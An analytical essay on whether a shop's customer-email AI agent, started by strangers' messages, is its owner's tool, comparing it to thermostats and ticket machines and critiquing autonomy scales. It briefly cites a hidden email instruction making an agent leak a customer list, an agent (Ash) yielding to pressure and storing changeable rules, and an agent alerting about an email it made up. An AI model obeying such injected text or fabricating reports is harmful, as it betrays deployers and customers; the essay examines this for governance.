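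By Karnofsky's definition, the shop's agent isn't a tool even when the owner starts it, because it pays refunds instead of recommending them. An agent that strangers start can still be a tool. Glean's *Customer email draft agent* describes one that starts when an email arrives from a chosen customer's domain. It gathers the relevant information and drafts a reply, which its owner reviews before deciding whether to send it. The safety that Karnofsky wanted depends more on who decides what to do with the agent's output than on who starts the agent.

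Even so, a stranger's message weakens one of his reassurances, because the stranger may have a motive to trick the user even if the tool has none. A driver rarely has to worry that someone has altered the map, but the owner would need to check the customer's claim as well as the recommendation.

### An argument that it isn't the deployer's tool

In everyday speech, "tool" covers more than Karnofsky's definition does. A thermostat acts without showing anyone a recommendation, and people still call it a tool. There is a simple argument that an agent like the shop's isn't its deployer's tool even in this everyday sense:

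1. A system is someone's tool in an action only if that person started or directed the action.
2. When a stranger's message starts a run, the deployer neither starts nor directs what the agent does.
3. So in that run, the agent is not the deployer's tool.

The argument is about single actions, not about who owns the agent. If a burglar takes a hammer from your shed and breaks your window with it, the hammer still belongs to you, but it was the burglar's tool when he broke the window. Similarly, the shop's agent could be the owner's tool on Monday, when the owner asks it for the week's sales figures, but not on Tuesday night.

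### Mousetraps, thermostats and locks

Suppose a mouse sets off a mousetrap while the householder is asleep. The trap is still the householder's tool for catching that mouse, since people buy mousetraps to catch mice while they sleep. Premise 1 would imply otherwise if directing an action required doing something at the time. So setting the trap must count as directing its action, even though setting it is only a structuring cause of the catch.

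A thermostat shows what kind of advance direction is enough. The owner sets it to 68 degrees. The weather determines when the heating comes on, but the owner chose the rule the thermostat follows. If a guest turns it up to 75, the guest directs the heating for the evening, although the thermostat still belongs to the owner.

A device can do things that the person who installed it didn't direct. A lock is its owner's tool when it keeps a stranger out, but when a burglar picks it, it opens, which is what the owner installed it to prevent. The owner's setup helps explain both outcomes, but only the first matches the owner's rule.

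We can therefore keep premise 1 if "directed" includes choosing in advance a rule that the system then follows. But "directed" must mean the same thing in premise 2, and the shop's owner did write instructions in advance. The fact that the owner was asleep or had never heard of the customer isn't enough to support premise 2, because the householder was also asleep and didn't know about the mouse.

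The examples also suggest that starting an action matters less than directing it. If the owner switched the agent to checking for mail every half hour, the owner's schedule would start each run and premise 2 would be false. The argument would no longer apply, even though the agent would pay the same refund under the same instructions while the owner slept.

### Detailed and vague instructions

If the agent pays for the teapot by following a definite refund rule, the owner directed the refund, much as a thermostat's owner directs the heating. In that case, premise 2 is false and the argument fails.

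An agent that judges whether its owner's rule applies is still following the rule. Deciding whether "it came in two halves" describes a breakage takes more judgment than a thermostat needs to compare two numbers, but a spam filter also judges messages that nobody foresaw, and we still call it a tool.

If the instruction is only "answer customers", premise 2 is true of some of the agent's actions and false of others. The owner directed the agent to reply to the teapot email but not to issue a refund, so the reply can be the work of the owner's tool even if the refund isn't.

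An owner who tells the agent to do what the sender asks lets the sender direct it, so premise 2 is true of almost everything the agent does.

If a hidden instruction in an email gets the agent to send out the customer list, the owner's refund policy, however careful, played no part in that result. Whether the argument holds for a given run therefore depends on what the owner's instructions settled and whether the agent followed them.

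### Four verdicts

Even when the argument succeeds, it doesn't establish what the agent is, if not a tool. There are at least four possible answers, and each implies a different way to keep the agent under control.

| Verdict | What best predicts its behavior | Main way to control it | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| The deployer's tool | The deployer's instructions | Improve the instructions | A mistake in them |
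| Briefly the sender's tool | The message | Limit who can write and what they can ask for | A malicious sender |
| A facility open to the public | The services on offer and the sender's choice among them | Limit the services | A harmful service, or a way around the limits |
| An agent | The model's own choices | Test the model, supervise it and restrict its access | Bad judgment or bad goals |

If the agent is the deployer's tool, its behavior shouldn't depend on anything the deployer's rule treats as irrelevant. The owner could test this with two emails about the same cracked teapot, one polite and one full of threats. If both get 32 dollars, the agent is following the rule. The agent Ash would have failed a test like this, since it gave way to a researcher who kept pressing.

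The idea that an agent briefly becomes the sender's tool fits Doug and Mira, agents that did odd jobs for researchers who had no authority over them. An agent like that is only as safe as the worst person who can write to it. The idea fits the teapot customer poorly, because the customer didn't know that an agent existed, couldn't see its instructions and couldn't stop it. We can benefit from a machine without using it as our tool, as when a motion sensor turns on a streetlight while we walk home. The idea fits better when the same customer writes at 2 a.m. about a chipped saucer because they know the software will answer.

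A ticket machine is a facility open to the public. It serves both the railroad, which sets the terms, and the passenger, who picks the ticket, so we don't have to choose whose tool it is. The comparison also helps explain the student's essay, which the owner's instructions allowed but which served only the student's purposes. The operator of a public facility can make it reasonably safe without knowing who will use it or why, because the worst a user can normally do is pick the worst option it offers. The comparison is weaker for an agent with a mailbox, which accepts anything a person can write instead of a fixed set of choices. The 50-dollar cap limits the shop's agent's payments in a similar way to a fixed set of choices, but it doesn't limit what the agent writes in its replies.

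A product that its makers call an agent may still be a tool. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), which covers 30 widely used products, uses "autonomy" to mean only automation without a human in the loop, "rather than independent volition". The shop's agent is clearly autonomous in that sense. The fourth verdict is the stronger claim that the model's own choices explain what happens better than the instructions or the message does.

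An action that neither the deployer nor the stranger asked for doesn't by itself show that an agent is no longer its deployer's tool. The madewithlove agent sent an alert about an email it had made up, but a broken thermostat can also heat a house all night, and it is still a tool. Following Bengio and colleagues, we would look for goal-directedness, a pattern of choices that favors some outcome even when the instructions and messages change. A deployer who found such a pattern couldn't rely on better instructions or stricter checks on senders, and would have to supervise the agent more like a new employee.

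I would call the shop's agent, with its definite refund rule, a public facility. It can still be the owner's tool when it pays for the teapot, just as a ticket machine is the railroad's tool for selling tickets. But this description depends on features the owner can easily change.

### What moves a system from one verdict to another

The first of these is how much latitude the owner gives the agent. If the owner replaces the refund rule with "keep customers happy", the agent might offer discounts, replacements or free teapots. It becomes more like the sender's tool if its model tends to do what people ask, and more like an agent in its own right if the model has its own consistent idea of how to keep customers happy.

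The agent's tools determine how much is at stake. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) separates autonomy from agency, which it defines as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. Its example is a hypothetical system that does calculations in the background all day without supervision, which has high autonomy but little agency because its only tool is a calculator. Similarly, if the shop's agent could only write replies, a sender who took it over completely could do little more than make it send embarrassing emails. Giving it a command line would raise the stakes, because a sender could then ask for actions that aren't on any preset list.

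An agent is closer to Karnofsky's kind of tool when its owner reviews its work, but people tend to review less over time. In *Blame My AI Agent*, Siegler (2026) describes letting several AI assistants sort his email. At first he also checked the inbox himself, but after a few months he was comfortable leaving it to them, and he jokes that anyone who doesn't hear back from him should blame the agent. He still turns down the replies they draft, because he wants to know what goes out in his name and finds reviewing the drafts tedious.

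Karnofsky suggested that people could gradually skip steps of human review, at least for collecting data, once it was clear that the steps worked as intended. That is reasonable when future cases will resemble past ones, but riskier with a public mailbox, because an attacker can choose a message unlike anything the agent has handled. If an agent has correctly refunded two hundred honest customers, that is good evidence that it will treat the next honest customer correctly, but much weaker evidence that it will stop the first skilled fraudster.

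Memory between runs makes it harder to treat the agent as a public facility. A ticket machine works the same way for each passenger, whatever the last one bought. If the shop's agent keeps notes, one sender can influence how it treats the next. Ash, for example, saved a link to rules that a researcher could later change. When a run depends on such notes, someone who wrote weeks ago may be in control, rather than the deployer or the current sender. Memory can also help a system pursue goals of its own. Bengio and colleagues argue that an AI needs some lasting state to keep track of a goal, which is one reason a Scientist AI would have none.

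### What autonomy scales leave out

Researchers have proposed several scales for how autonomous an agent is. Most measure how much a person is involved but not which person, so they don't show whether the agent works for its deployer or for strangers.

Feng and colleagues define five levels by the user's role. At level 1 the user is an operator, who makes the plans and asks the agent for help. At level 2 the user is a collaborator, who shares the work, and at level 3 a consultant, whom the agent asks for advice. At level 4 the user is an approver, who steps in only when the agent needs permission or can't continue alone. At level 5 the user is an observer, who can read the logs and press an emergency off-switch but can't otherwise intervene.

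They define the user as whoever makes the initial request, whether a person or another AI. This does record who does the initiating, but it means that the shop agent's user is the customer. The scale seems to assume that the user is also the person supervising the agent. At the shop the customer can't read the logs or turn anything off, and the owner can do both. The agent's level therefore depends on whom we count as the user:

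| What the shop's agent does | Closest level if the customer is the user | Closest level if the owner is the user |
|---|---|---|
| Pays the refund without asking anyone | 5 (observer) | 5 (observer) |
| Asks the customer for a photo, then pays | 4 (approver) | 5 (observer) |
| Drafts an offer for the owner to approve | 5 (observer) | 4 (approver) |

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which companies can use to rate the risks of agents they build themselves, adopts the five levels and calls for stricter controls at the higher ones. If a company counted the customer as the user, an agent that asked strangers many questions would get a lower level and looser controls. But a stranger who answers the agent's questions isn't supervising it, and a dishonest one gets more chances to mislead it. In the attacks that He and colleagues tested, the danger came from the attacker's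 involvement over many turns.

Other scales also don't distinguish agents by who can start them. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of ways to classify agents, includes a level at which an AI plays a substantive role "but only when invoked by a human". The shop's agent would meet that condition every time a customer wrote, and so would an agent that only its owner could start. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) profiles agents by grading their autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. These profiles distinguish a narrow assistant from a powerful general-purpose system, but two otherwise identical agents could have the same four grades even if one had a private mailbox and the other a public address.

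A scale could fix this by grading the deployer's involvement and separately listing who else can start the agent. Feng and colleagues propose measuring autonomy by first running an agent on a set of tasks without help, then letting a standby user become gradually more involved until the agent succeeds often enough. For an agent that answers strangers, this test would also need to separate two people, a deployer who helps only when the agent asks and a sender who may be trying to make it fail.
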